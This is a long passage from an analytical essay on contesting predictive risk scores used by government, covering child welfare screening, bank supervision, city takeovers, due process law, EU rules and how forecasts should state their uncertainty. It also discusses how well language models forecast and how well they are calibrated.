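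Dare and Gambrill also insist on comparing the tool with what staff would decide without it, so its false alarms count against it only if the alternative has fewer. They write that it is "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument. But the objection to burdens without fault is one such argument, because even a more accurate forecast doesn't show that anyone has done wrong. Another is that the most accurate model may predict the wrong outcome, as a model of foster placement arguably does.

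They take the burdens seriously, though. They warn that a family may bear the stigma of a high score because of "conduct that might never come to pass", and that the stigma may even raise the risk. So they attach conditions to their approval:

- Staff should not treat people with high scores as if they had already harmed a child.
- Only trained staff who need the scores should see them.
- The response should be supportive and as unintrusive as possible.
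- The county should have effective services to offer and enough money to run them.

In its *Ethical Analysis* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services said it agreed with Dare and Gambrill's conclusions. The condition about support is the hardest to meet, because an investigation can end with a parent in jail or a child in foster care. Dare and Gambrill also relied on a safeguard that the county cut back when it introduced the tool. Until then, staff had to visit the home before deciding on a report about any child under seven, and Dare and Gambrill noted that staff became less inclined to investigate Black families when they made these visits.

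The review was not fully independent. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) lists both reviewers as members of the group that won the contract to build the tool. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but the county had no outside ethicist's opinion when it went ahead.

In *Preventive Justice* (2014), the Oxford legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm, but argue that it should presume each person harmless and justify any coercion that departs from this presumption. For detention, the most severe preventive measure, they look for a serious danger and a record of serious violence. They write mostly about criminal justice and detention, and a home visit is much milder. Applied to child welfare, their approach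 would probably allow a short visit after a worrying call, but would not allow a risk score to replace evidence about the parents when a judge considers foster care.

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) ask whether predictive tools are as accurate, fair and efficient as their developers promise. They illustrate the problem with a fictional state, West Dakota, that drops its minimum driving age and licenses anyone who passes a driving test and has a low predicted risk of an accident. Wealth and neighborhood predict accidents, so families move to richer areas to improve their scores. Teenagers who are denied a license can appeal, but nobody can tell them what to dispute.

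Wang and colleagues then examined eight real systems, including the AFST, and found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in each. The flaws include predicting the wrong target, unequal errors between groups, and no satisfactory way to contest a decision. They conclude that such tools are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that the developer should have to justify a tool before anyone uses it, rather than critics having to prove harm afterwards. In the abstract of the 2024 version, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues state the thesis differently, claiming that these systems fail on their own terms.

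Putting the burden of proof on the agency makes sense for families, because the agency has the data and the power. But the human judgment that a tool replaces isn't automatically legitimate either, and Dare and Gambrill are right that somebody has to compare the two. The trial in Larimer County, where access to scores reduced injuries, is the kind of justification Wang and colleagues ask for, but it supports using a score only to decide which reports deserve more attention. Wang and colleagues' argument is also limited to decisions about individuals, so it doesn't cover bank ratings or city stress scores.

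### The three factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Once the state has a good enough reason to act, US courts decide how much procedure it owes by a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency reviewed his answers to a questionnaire and reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, concluded that he was no longer disabled, and stopped his payments. He argued that he should have had a hearing first, as the Court had required in 1970 for people losing welfare. The Court told judges to weigh three factors:

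- the private interest that the state's action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure gets the decision wrong, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

The test, treated as arithmetic, requires a safeguard when the number of errors it prevents, multiplied by the harm of each, exceeds its cost. Suppose a county flags 1,000 families a year, 30 of them only because of mistakes in their records. Checking the records with each family costs $25 and catches 20 of the mistakes. If a needless investigation costs the family and the county a combined $3,000, the checks prevent $60,000 of harm for $25,000. If they caught only five mistakes, they would prevent $15,000 of harm, and the test would not require them. The Court did not use a formula, and it warned that more is at stake than weighing financial burdens case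 by case.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. It reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, and that doctors' reports are more reliable than testimony about a person's life. He could get back pay if he won later, and before the payments stopped he had many protections, including the agency's provisional reasons, access to his file and time to respond. But a final decision after a hearing took more than a year. Justice William Brennan noted in dissent that the family had lost their home to foreclosure and had to sleep in one bed.

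In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Court judged the risk of error by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A procedure can therefore be constitutional and still fail a particular person badly. Precision has the same limitation, because it averages over all the cases a forecast flags. Error rates can also depend heavily on which decisions are counted. One side cited a 58.6 percent reversal rate among appealed decisions, and the other cited an overall rate of 3.3 percent. The first overstates the error rate because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and the second understates it because some people with strong cases never do.

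The table applies the three factors to a family that a score flags for investigation, a bank that gets an MRA and a city that gets an emergency manager.

| | Family | Bank | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest at stake | Privacy and reputation, and possibly custody later | Money, staff time and freedom to run the business | Residents' control of their government |
| Likely errors | Wrong or misleading records | Misjudging how likely or serious the harm is | Unreliable accounts, or treating a passing shortfall as an emergency |
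| Value of hearing the party first | High for correcting records, but it could alert an abusive parent | High, since the bank knows its own books | High, since officials can explain the accounts |
| Need for speed | Often strong | Usually weak for an MRA | Usually weak |

### Families, banks and cities in court

Due process applies only when the state takes away "liberty" or "property", and US appeals courts have generally held that a child welfare investigation alone does neither. Caseworkers usually need consent, a court order or an emergency to enter a home, and parents have strong procedural rights if the agency seeks to remove a child. But the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) influences the decision to investigate, which comes before these constitutional protections begin.

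A bank is in a better position because it supplied most of the data, meets its examiners, and gets their reasons in writing. Since 1994 Congress has required each federal banking agency to run an internal appeals process for significant supervisory decisions. The procedure gets more demanding as the action gets more severe. If the agency wants a cease-and-desist order, it normally has to file charges and offer a hearing, and the bank can then go to a federal appeals court.

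Seizing a bank is the exception, because regulators can do it before any hearing. In *Fahey*, the U.S. Supreme Court called this "drastic" but allowed it, because a bank can't keep its credit while officials publicly investigate it. A hearing on whether a bank is about to fail could start the run that the regulator is trying to prevent.

*Fahey* gives only limited support for seizing a bank on a forecast alone. The regulations at the time listed "imminent danger of becoming impaired" as a ground for seizure, but the regulators accused the Long Beach managers of misconduct, including falsified records and the unlawful removal of a $50,000 cashier's check. The shareholders had persuaded a lower court to block the administrative hearing, so the Supreme Court had to assume the regulators could prove their charges. The Court also left open the possibility of a remedy if officials destroy a bank's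 credit "maliciously, wantonly, and without cause".

Since *Trenton*, a city has had no claim of its own under the Fourteenth Amendment, and the *Mathews* factors do not apply to it. Its residents can sue, but the Michigan residents who lost in *Phillips v. Snyder* (2016), the Sixth Circuit's ruling on emergency managers, had claimed a right to elect local officials, not a right to a hearing. The trial judge had also allowed their claim that the law discriminated against African Americans to proceed, but it never reached the appeals court because both sides agreed to drop it, leaving it open to be raised again, so that the appeal could go ahead.

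Michigan's law sets out a long procedure for declaring a financial emergency. One of 18 listed events must occur before a state official can begin a preliminary review. A state board then decides whether the city is under "probable financial stress". If the board finds that it is, the governor appoints a review team, which has 60 days to report. The governor then has ten days to decide whether there is an emergency. The city can appeal that decision to a state court.

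A city with no due process rights against its state gets months of review, while a family with strong constitutional rights may first learn of its screening score's effect when an investigator arrives. This is partly because a child may be in danger this week, whereas cities go broke slowly. But mayors probably also have more influence over takeover laws than parents under investigation have over screening rules. Families need statutory procedural protections more than cities do because the courts step in so late.

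### Scores that nobody can check

The clearest US ruling on secret scores is *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, decided in 2017 by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued over a system that rated teachers by how much their students' test scores grew compared with the state average. A software company, SAS, calculated the ratings and kept its method secret. The school district wanted at least 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective to leave.

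The district admitted that it did not check the company's calculations and that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, even with much more access to the code than any teacher would get. The district would not promptly correct a mistake in one score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might change everyone else's score. Judge Stephen Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility". He compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed. In that 1982 case, an appeals court held that due process entitled the controllers to their own test of the samples.

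Smith refused to dismiss the teachers' procedural claim. He accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but held that a public agency can't use secret scores for high-stakes decisions about jobs. In his view, the remedy was to drop the policy and leave the trade secrets protected. The case settled that October, and the district agreed to stop using the method and to pay $237,000 of the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). Because there was no final judgment and a trial court's opinion does not bind other courts, the ruling has influence mainly through its reasoning.

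The teachers lost their other claims, which were more relevant to typical forecasts. According to Education Week (2017), the method put teachers of high-achieving students and of students learning English at risk of lower scores. Smith held that even if the scores measured teaching poorly, using them was rational enough to satisfy the Constitution, which lets governments use "blunt tools". By this reasoning, due process protects people from a miscalculated score but not from a correctly calculated score that predicts badly. A family could challenge its score on the grounds that the county had confused its records with someone else's, but not on the grounds that half of families with the same score never had a child removed.

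How much a decision depends on the score also matters. Smith cited *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin ruling that a judge could consider a computerized risk assessment in sentencing if it did not determine the sentence. The Houston district said that its scores were only one factor, but Smith didn't believe it, because the district had set targets for removing teachers with low scores and had made low scores an official reason for not renewing a contract.

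Allegheny County is much more open than Houston was. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020), anyone can ask for the AFST's weights. But to check its own score, a family also needs to know that the score exists and have the data used to calculate it. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that families and their lawyers are not allowed to know their scores. The county therefore gives families no way to check them.

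Danielle Citron, a law professor, anticipated some of these problems in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Officials normally make a rule in public and then apply it to a person who can contest its application. Citron argued that software blurs these two stages, because a programmer who misreads a rule changes it for everyone, without public debate beforehand or an effective hearing afterwards. In her main example, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's system for awarding public benefits. She proposed that systems record which facts and rules produced each decision, and that hearing officers explain how much they relied on the computer.

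Her proposals apply to forecasts, but her idea of an error only partly applies. A lawyer can compare Colorado's software with the statute and find the mistake. A model learns its weights from past cases, so there is no statute to compare them with. The closest things to rules are the choices people made, such as predicting foster placement and investigating by default at scores of 18 or higher. An agency can open those choices to public comment before it uses the model, which would do more than an individual hearing.

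### Scoring under European law

The European Union gives people more rights against scores than the US does. Its data protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Credit-scoring companies used to argue that this rule did not apply to them because they only supplied a number and the lender made the decision.

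In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument that a company that only produces a score makes no decision. The case was about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, who asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and called the rest a trade secret. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might not be able to get an explanation from either company, because the lender doesn't know how the score works and the scoring company could say it hadn't decided anything.

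If a European county used the AFST, its lawyers would have to ask how heavily screeners rely on it. A default to investigate at a score of 18 or above suggests heavy reliance, but Allegheny's staff often departed from that default in the early years, which suggests they used their own judgment. Making legal duties depend on reliance creates an awkward incentive, since an agency that lets staff ignore a good forecast has fewer duties than one that makes them follow it. A national law can also authorize automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards.

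In February 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. It held that people are entitled to an explanation, in terms they can understand, of how the company actually used their data. Giving them a complicated formula is not enough, but telling them how much a change in their data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority has to weigh the secret against the person's right to an explanation.

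The EU's 2024 AI Act comes close to accepting, for crime prediction, the objection that people should not bear burdens when they have done nothing wrong. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

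For other uses it calls high-risk, the Act requires safeguards such as good data, record-keeping and human oversight, and it gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them. The list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, but it does not name the screening of child welfare reports. These duties were originally set to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses on this list. Even under the original timetable, public authorities have until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, so people an agency scored in late 2026 can't count on these protections yet.

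### What a useful right to contest contains

People can't contest a forecast they don't know about, so the authority has to tell them. The right time depends on how dangerous advance notice would be. A city can get notice before the state acts, but a bank facing seizure has to get it afterwards. Parents may have to be told when the investigator arrives or soon after, because an earlier warning could give an abusive parent time to hide an injury.

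The notice should list the model's inputs. Wang and colleagues say that people need access to their data and to details of the model, but for most families the data matter more. A parent of the hungry six-year-old whose teacher called the hotline can't usefully argue about the model's 126 weights, but can see at once that the county's file includes the jail record of another man with the father's name.

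The reasons should show which inputs made the difference. This is easy for a logistic regression, because each measurement adds its own amount to a total that determines the probability. Suppose a county investigates when the predicted risk is 30 percent or more, which corresponds to a total of about −0.85. The family's total is −0.60, a risk of 35 percent. The mistaken jail record contributed 0.50 of that, so without it the total would be −1.10 and the risk 25 percent, below the threshold. The county can explain this to the parents in one sentence. Explaining a more complex model's prediction requires approximations, which is a reason to choose a simple model when it predicts about as well.

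People also need a way to correct the data. When a record is wrong, the agency should promptly recalculate the score and fix the record in the shared database, or the mistake will reappear with the next call. Some records are accurate but misleading. For example, a file may correctly show that a former partner in a custody dispute made three reports in 90 days, all unfounded. Deleting the reports would make the file inaccurate, but the parents should be able to add an explanation for the next screener, and the agency should be able to leave the reports out of the score.

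Finally, someone with the power to depart from the score has to review the case. That person needs information the model didn't have and must be free to disagree with it. In Houston, the district judged principals partly on whether it met its target for removing teachers with low scores, which gave them a reason not to disagree with the scores. An agency could instead ask reviewers to write down their reasons whether they follow the score or depart from it, so that following it isn't less work.

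Wang and colleagues argue that all this would cancel out much of the efficiency that makes predictive tools attractive. That is a stronger objection for a company that wants to remove people from its decisions than for an agency that already employs people to make them. At Allegheny's volume of reports, roughly 20 high-scoring families a day would get a notice. If one in ten replied, the county would review two cases a day. More would probably reply if the notices were clear, but even ten a day would be a modest workload for a county of that size.

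People can answer an accusation by showing that they didn't do it, but a parent can't show that a child would not have come to harm over the next two years. A reviewer therefore can't decide whether the forecast was right, but can decide whether the records are correct, whether the agency has missed something important, and whether what it knows about the family justifies the step it wants to take. A worrying call and a high score may be enough for a home visit, but to place a child in foster care, the agency should need evidence that would persuade a judge who had never seen the score.

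## How a forecast should state its uncertainty

A parent, a mayor or a bank can contest a forecast only if it is definite. The forecast "This city is at high risk of fiscal distress" can hardly ever turn out wrong, because it includes no specific event or date.

### What a usable forecast contains

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) quotes the typical output of a program that estimates how likely a person is to become violent, which experts can use in psychiatric commitment hearings. It puts the likelihood of a violent act in the next several months "between 20 and 32 percent, with a best estimate of 26 percent." That is better than most official warnings, but "several months" could mean three or nine, and the output leaves out whether the person will be on a locked ward or at home, which the court has to decide.

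The table sets a vague warning about an invented city beside a usable one.

| Part | Vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Fiscal distress | The city misses a payroll or a debt payment, according to the state auditor |
| Period | In the near term | January 1 to December 31, 2027 |
| Probability | Elevated | 12 percent |
| How far that could be wrong | Not given | 6 to 22 percent |
| What the authority does | Not given | The 12 percent assumes no state aid. With a $4 million loan by March, the figure is 5 percent |

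Naming the auditor settles in advance who decides whether the event happened. Forecasting researchers routinely do this. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) name the source that will resolve each question. One question asks whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6 percent, and the national statistics office's August 13 release gives the answer.

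The last row is the hardest to fill in. Suppose a state lent money to 100 cities, of which 30 later defaulted, and did not lend to 900 others, of which 45 defaulted. A conditional forecast of 30 percent risk if the state lends and 5 percent if it doesn't would be accurate, but it would be a bad reason to refuse a loan, because the state lends to the weakest cities. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) makes the same distinction with elections: a bad economy may bring a party to power and then continue, without the party having caused it. Officials need the probabilities of default with and without the loan for the same city. A forecaster can estimate these more closely by comparing only cities with similar cash, debt and tax income, but this corrects only for the differences the forecaster includes.

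### What a rank or a color leaves out

Suppose 20 of a state's 2,000 towns will run out of money within two years, and the state labels the 100 with the highest forecast risk red. If 10 of the 20 are among them, the other 90 red towns will not run out of money in that time. The forecast risks of the red towns might range from 4 to 60 percent. A town at 4 percent needs a phone call and one at 60 percent needs an emergency plan, but newspapers would report both as red.

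A rank also hides changes in overall risk. If a recession doubles every town's risk, the state still colors 100 towns red. The AFST's scale of 1 to 20 has the same property.

Most of the companies in a forecast's top risk band can be healthy. *V4FinBench* (2026) covers over a million yearly records of companies in Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. In about 0.3 percent of them, the company was one year away from severe distress. In one test, a strong method based on decision trees ranked companies with an AUC of 0.937, but its F1, which combines precision and the share of distressed companies caught, was only 0.218. If those two were equal, each would be about 22 percent, and nearly four in five flagged companies would be healthy. The test included all the available distressed companies but only a sample of the healthy ones, so flags would be wrong more often in practice.

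Color ratings are quick to read, and the difference between 11 and 12 percent is too small to matter. An agency can keep the colors and print the frequency beside them, as in "Red: about 10 in 100 towns like this ran out of money within two years."

### Too little data

A probability estimated from few cases could easily have come out differently. If 8 of 40 comparable towns ran out of money, the estimate is 20 percent, and the usual 95 percent margin is

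1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the estimate and n the number of towns. Here that is about 12 points, so the interval runs from 8 to 32 percent. With 80 failures among 400 towns it narrows to between 16 and 24 percent.

The formula is unreliable when failures are very rare. If none of 300 towns failed, it gives a margin of zero, as if there were certainly no risk. But if the true risk were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures among 300 towns would still be about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰), so a risk of up to 1 percent remains plausible. As a rule of thumb, after n cases without a failure, the upper limit on the risk is about 3/n.

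These intervals describe a group's average risk. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) defines a group's risk as the mean of its members' individual risks. A group of towns with an interval of 16 to 24 percent could therefore include some towns with a 2 percent risk and others with a 70 percent risk. More data on the same group will narrow the interval but won't show which towns have the higher risk.

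### Good models that disagree

Statisticians can usually build many models that are about equally accurate overall but make different predictions for the same person. They call this predictive multiplicity. An agency that uses one of these models will rarely know what the others would have predicted.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how much a verdict depends on the choice of scoring rule for prisons in Catalonia, where staff have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. They built 78 simple rules that performed about equally well. Two rules picked at random gave the same verdict on an inmate 91 percent of the time. But all 78 agreed on only about 70 percent of inmates, so the choice of rule could have changed the verdict for the other 30 percent, most of them close to the threshold. The two figures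 are compatible because a case is disputed even if only one rule differs from the rest, and then only 77 of the 3,003 possible pairs disagree.

Models can disagree much more than this. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) retrained a model 101 times on resampled data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. For nearly a quarter of the people, the prediction was effectively a coin toss. Singh and Castillo suggest that their rules agreed more partly because the rules had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising a person's score for progress in rehabilitation.

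Models can agree and still be wrong, though. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes a rule of thumb that retrained models disagree about as often as they err. The Catalan rules disagreed only 9 percent of the time, although such rules were wrong about roughly a third of inmates, because they were mostly wrong about the same people. Every model trained to predict foster placement could likewise agree about a family while sharing the flaw in that target.

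When models disagree, Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest of the scores. In their test, this cut false alarms among inmates who did not return to prison from 43 percent under their basic model to 28 percent, but raised misses among those who did return from 17 to 31 percent. Giving the inmate the benefit of the doubt makes sense when the state wants to prolong a punishment. In child protection, the same policy would leave the child to bear the risk that the low score is wrong. A county could instead report the disagreement, as "61 of 78 models flag this family", and let the reviewer weigh it. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues for using such disagreement to show how reliable a prediction is for each person.

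A difference between models matters less if staff give the score little weight. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) worked with a selective American university on 19,545 applications and showed admissions officers a score from one of two similar models, chosen at random. The models put over 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the scale, yet which score an officer saw barely changed who got in. No rule tied the score to a decision. Where a score of 18 triggers an investigation by default, a difference between models is much more likely to affect the family.

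### A world that has changed

Intervals and disagreement between models will not show when past data have stopped being a good guide, because all the models learned from the same data. In Catalonia, 44 percent of inmates released from 2010 to 2014 returned to prison within five years, the period covered by the region's prediction tool, compared with 29 percent of those released in 2019.

If only the base rate has moved, a forecaster can correct for it. Odds are p/(1 − p), and

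new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

Correcting a 60 percent forecast from a base rate of 44 percent to one of 29 percent lowers it to 44 percent. The forecast's odds of 1.5 are multiplied by 0.52, the ratio of the odds at the two base rates, which gives odds of 0.78. The correction fails if the warning signs have changed meaning, as when rising interest rates made long-term government bonds a danger to banks.

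Testing a model on years later than its training data measures how much accuracy it loses when conditions change, but only for changes that have already happened. A forecast should therefore also name the conditions it assumes, such as interest rates staying below 4 percent.

### A probability for one town or one family

Dawid asks what the risk is that a student called Karl will fail his statistics exam. One could use the share of his other exams that Karl has failed, or the share of other students who have failed statistics. Both are real frequencies, and they will usually differ. Combining them would be better, but Dawid points out that it's far from obvious how.

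Suppose 30 percent of families with three earlier reports have a child placed in foster care, compared with 12 percent of families in which a parent has finished drug treatment. A forecast for a family that fits both descriptions could use only families like it, but the county may have just nine of those, two of which had a child removed, and a figure based on nine families is nearly useless. Each added detail makes the group more relevant but smaller, until it contains only the family itself, as Dawid shows with the example of a man called Sam.

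Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it has practical effects. In the review *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, the cardiologist Stern (2010) notes that valid medical methods can give very different risk estimates for the same patient.

People usually defend an individual probability by saying it is calibrated, but this is a weak defense because calibrated forecasts may still not separate the cases that will fail from the rest. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that a calibrated score still leaves open what the number means for one person. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) replies that there is no single true probability, since people construct probabilities with models and calibration ties them to observed frequencies. Both positions lead to roughly the same practical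 advice, that a forecast should state its comparison group and the information it is based on. A parent who objects that "we are not like those families" is questioning the forecast, and a reviewer ought to answer.

### Conformal prediction

Some statisticians prefer to give a list of possible outcomes that should include the right one a chosen share of the time, say 90 percent. Conformal prediction builds such lists from any model. For towns that may run out of money, it works like this:

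1. Set aside past cases that the model did not train on, say 1,000 towns, 20 of which failed.
2. Score each one by subtracting from 1 the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A town with a forecast risk of 4 percent scores 0.04 if it survived and 0.96 if it failed.
3. Sort the scores and find the one at position (1,000 + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, which is the 901st smallest. Suppose it is 0.15.
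4. For a new town, list every outcome that would score 0.15 or less.

The forecast lists the outcomes that fit each town well enough. A town with a 4 percent risk of failure gets the list "survives", and one with a 90 percent risk gets "fails". A town with a 30 percent risk gets an empty list because neither outcome fits, and someone should review it by hand. As long as new towns resemble the old ones, at least 90 percent of lists will contain the true outcome.

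That guarantee covers all towns taken together, and nearly all towns survive. Suppose none of the 20 failed towns had a forecast of 85 percent or more, as is normal for a rare event. All their lists then leave out "fails", but the method still meets its target because of 901 survivors. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) found the same problem in drug data. With a 90 percent target, the lists included the true answer for only 4.2 percent of the rare cases in a dataset on toxicity in clinical trials.

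The remedy is to set a separate cutoff for each outcome. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), this brought coverage of the rare outcome to an average of 92.2 percent across 15 datasets. In the town example, the cutoff for failures is the 19th smallest of 20 scores. If that score is 0.97, "fails" goes on the list of every town with a risk of 3 percent or more, which might be a quarter of the state's towns. The drug lists grew only modestly, but lists will grow a lot wherever a model is poor at telling failures from non-failures.

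The separate cutoff also requires enough failures. With eight set aside, step 3 calls for the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist, so "fails" has to go on every list. The United States has about eight municipal bankruptcies a year. The guarantee also does not hold for a particular town, since *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) notes that coverage for every single case is unattainable without further assumptions.

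### Declining to forecast

A model can also abstain when it is unsure and pass the case to a person. This is sensible, but it can make the model look far better than it is if accuracy is measured only on the cases it answers. Suppose a model covers 10,000 banks, 29 of which will fail. It answers "will not fail" for 9,500 of them and abstains on 500, including 25 of the failures. Its answers are right 99.96 percent of the time, but it has predicted no failures. In effect it has flagged 500 banks, 5 percent of them correctly, which helps only if examiners treat an abstention as a reason to visit.

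Abstention also relies on a model's confidence tending to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in some small language models. The AUC ranged from around 0.4, worse than chance, to nearly 0.9, and was highest on the tasks the models already did well.

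### Numbers or words

The OCC and FDIC refused to attach a number to "likely" because they thought it would give false precision. An interval such as "between 10 and 40 percent" largely avoids that problem, since it is no more precise than the evidence supports. People also interpret words like "likely" differently.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has tried to give phrases about probability fixed meanings. In its reports "likely" means at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent. Readers still tend to place the phrases closer to 50 percent than the panel intends, and their interpretation varies with their political views. Verma, Howgego and Padma describe a study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, in which half saw only the phrases and half also saw the numbers in brackets. Those who saw the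 numbers came closer to the intended meaning. A separate table of definitions helps less, because readers often ignore it. Budescu (2016), a psychologist, advised the panel to redefine its terms to match how the public already understands them. That would help on average, but Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, found from a quiz with over 150,000 answers that people can interpret the same words very differently.

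The wording of a forecast also affects what readers think about. According to *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, "unlikely" makes people think of reasons why the event won't happen, whereas "a small probability" does not. Nearly every failure that a supervisor worries about is unlikely. If an examiner writes "failure is unlikely" about a bank with a 15 percent risk, some fifty times the ordinary rate, the reader will probably worry too little.

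In five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that stating uncertainty lowered trust only slightly. Most of the loss came from stating it in words rather than as a numerical range. This is some reassurance for officials who fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Stating uncertainty can also improve decisions. In an experiment by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012), volunteers deciding when to salt a town's roads did better, and trusted the forecast more, when they saw the probability of frost as well as the predicted temperature. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because volunteers in a game have less at stake than a bank examiner.

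The law may still need to state its standard in words, because a court has to apply it to cases nobody foresaw, but the examiner can write a range in the file.

### How well calibrated language models are

Language models can now produce forecasts in this form, with reasons, and on ordinary questions about world events they match the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024. But Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that current professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance. A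 year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points.

Calibration varies more between models than accuracy does. Wang, Wang and Deng measured the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies on 287 questions. The gap was 5.8 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 11.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, although the two were almost equally accurate. With so few questions split across ten probability bands, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a gap of about 6 points by chance, so GPT-6 Astra did about as well as a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be expected to do on this test.

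These benchmarks mostly cover topics such as elections, company results and economic statistics, and provide little evidence about events with a 1 percent chance. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill et al., 2026) tested forecasts of rare events directly in simulated worlds, including an open-source version of the game SimCity. It replayed each world 1,000 times to learn the true probabilities. In the city game, the rare events had an average probability of 1.5 percent, and the 24 models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 percent. Some of this gap is an artifact, because any imperfect forecaster will look too high on questions chosen for having low true probabilities. The models also ran on their lowest reasoning settings, and more capable models overshot less. Still, a supervisor who used forecasts like these to examine every bank with a risk above 1.25 percent would examine nearly all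 of them.

The models' ranges were also poor. In a strategy game, ranges meant to contain 90 percent of outcomes contained 22 to 77 percent, depending on the model.

Forecasting what happens if an authority acts is a separate skill. In a simulated epidemic, all 23 models that answered every question did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccination program. Without vaccination, though, only 7 of 24 beat the standard epidemic equations. Alexander reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute think AI is still worse than superforecasters at conditional questions.

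There is little direct evidence on AI forecasts of institutional failure, and it comes from older models. In *V4FinBench*, Llama-3-8B, a small 2024 model, predicted company distress a year ahead with an AUC of 0.568 after extra training, while decision trees reached 0.937 on the same records. *Are Foundation Models Useful for Bankruptcy Prediction?* (2025) found that language models' stated probabilities of bankruptcy were badly calibrated and clustered on a few values. Today's models may do much better, but a supervisor has no published evidence that they do.

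In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), training on real outcomes cut a language model's calibration gap from 17.4 to 5.3 points, but bank and city failures supply far fewer outcomes to train on. For now it seems safer to use a language model to pick out the warning signs in council minutes or examination notes, and a simple model fitted to past failures to set the probability.

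## How to check a forecast that someone has acted on

Suppose a state forecasts that each of 100 cities has a 30 percent chance of running out of money within two years. It has enough staff to help 50 of them, which it picks by lottery. Two years later, 15 of the 50 cities without help have run out of money, and so have 5 of the 50 with help. The forecast was right, because 30 percent of the cities without help ran out of money. But an auditor who counts all 100 cities together will find 20 failures where the state forecast 30, and will probably conclude that the state overstated the risk.

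The state can answer the auditor only because it held a lottery. If it had helped all 100 cities, about 10 would have failed, and the state could not have told from the records whether the forecast was right and the help worked, or the forecast was three times too high and the help did nothing.

Even with the lottery, the estimate is rough. In this example, the failure rate was 20 percentage points lower in the group that got help, but with 50 cities in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 35 points.

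### Outcomes that nobody sees

In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns from. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the difficulty that arises when an earlier decision determines which labels exist. For example, a judge deciding bail finds out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the defendant goes free.

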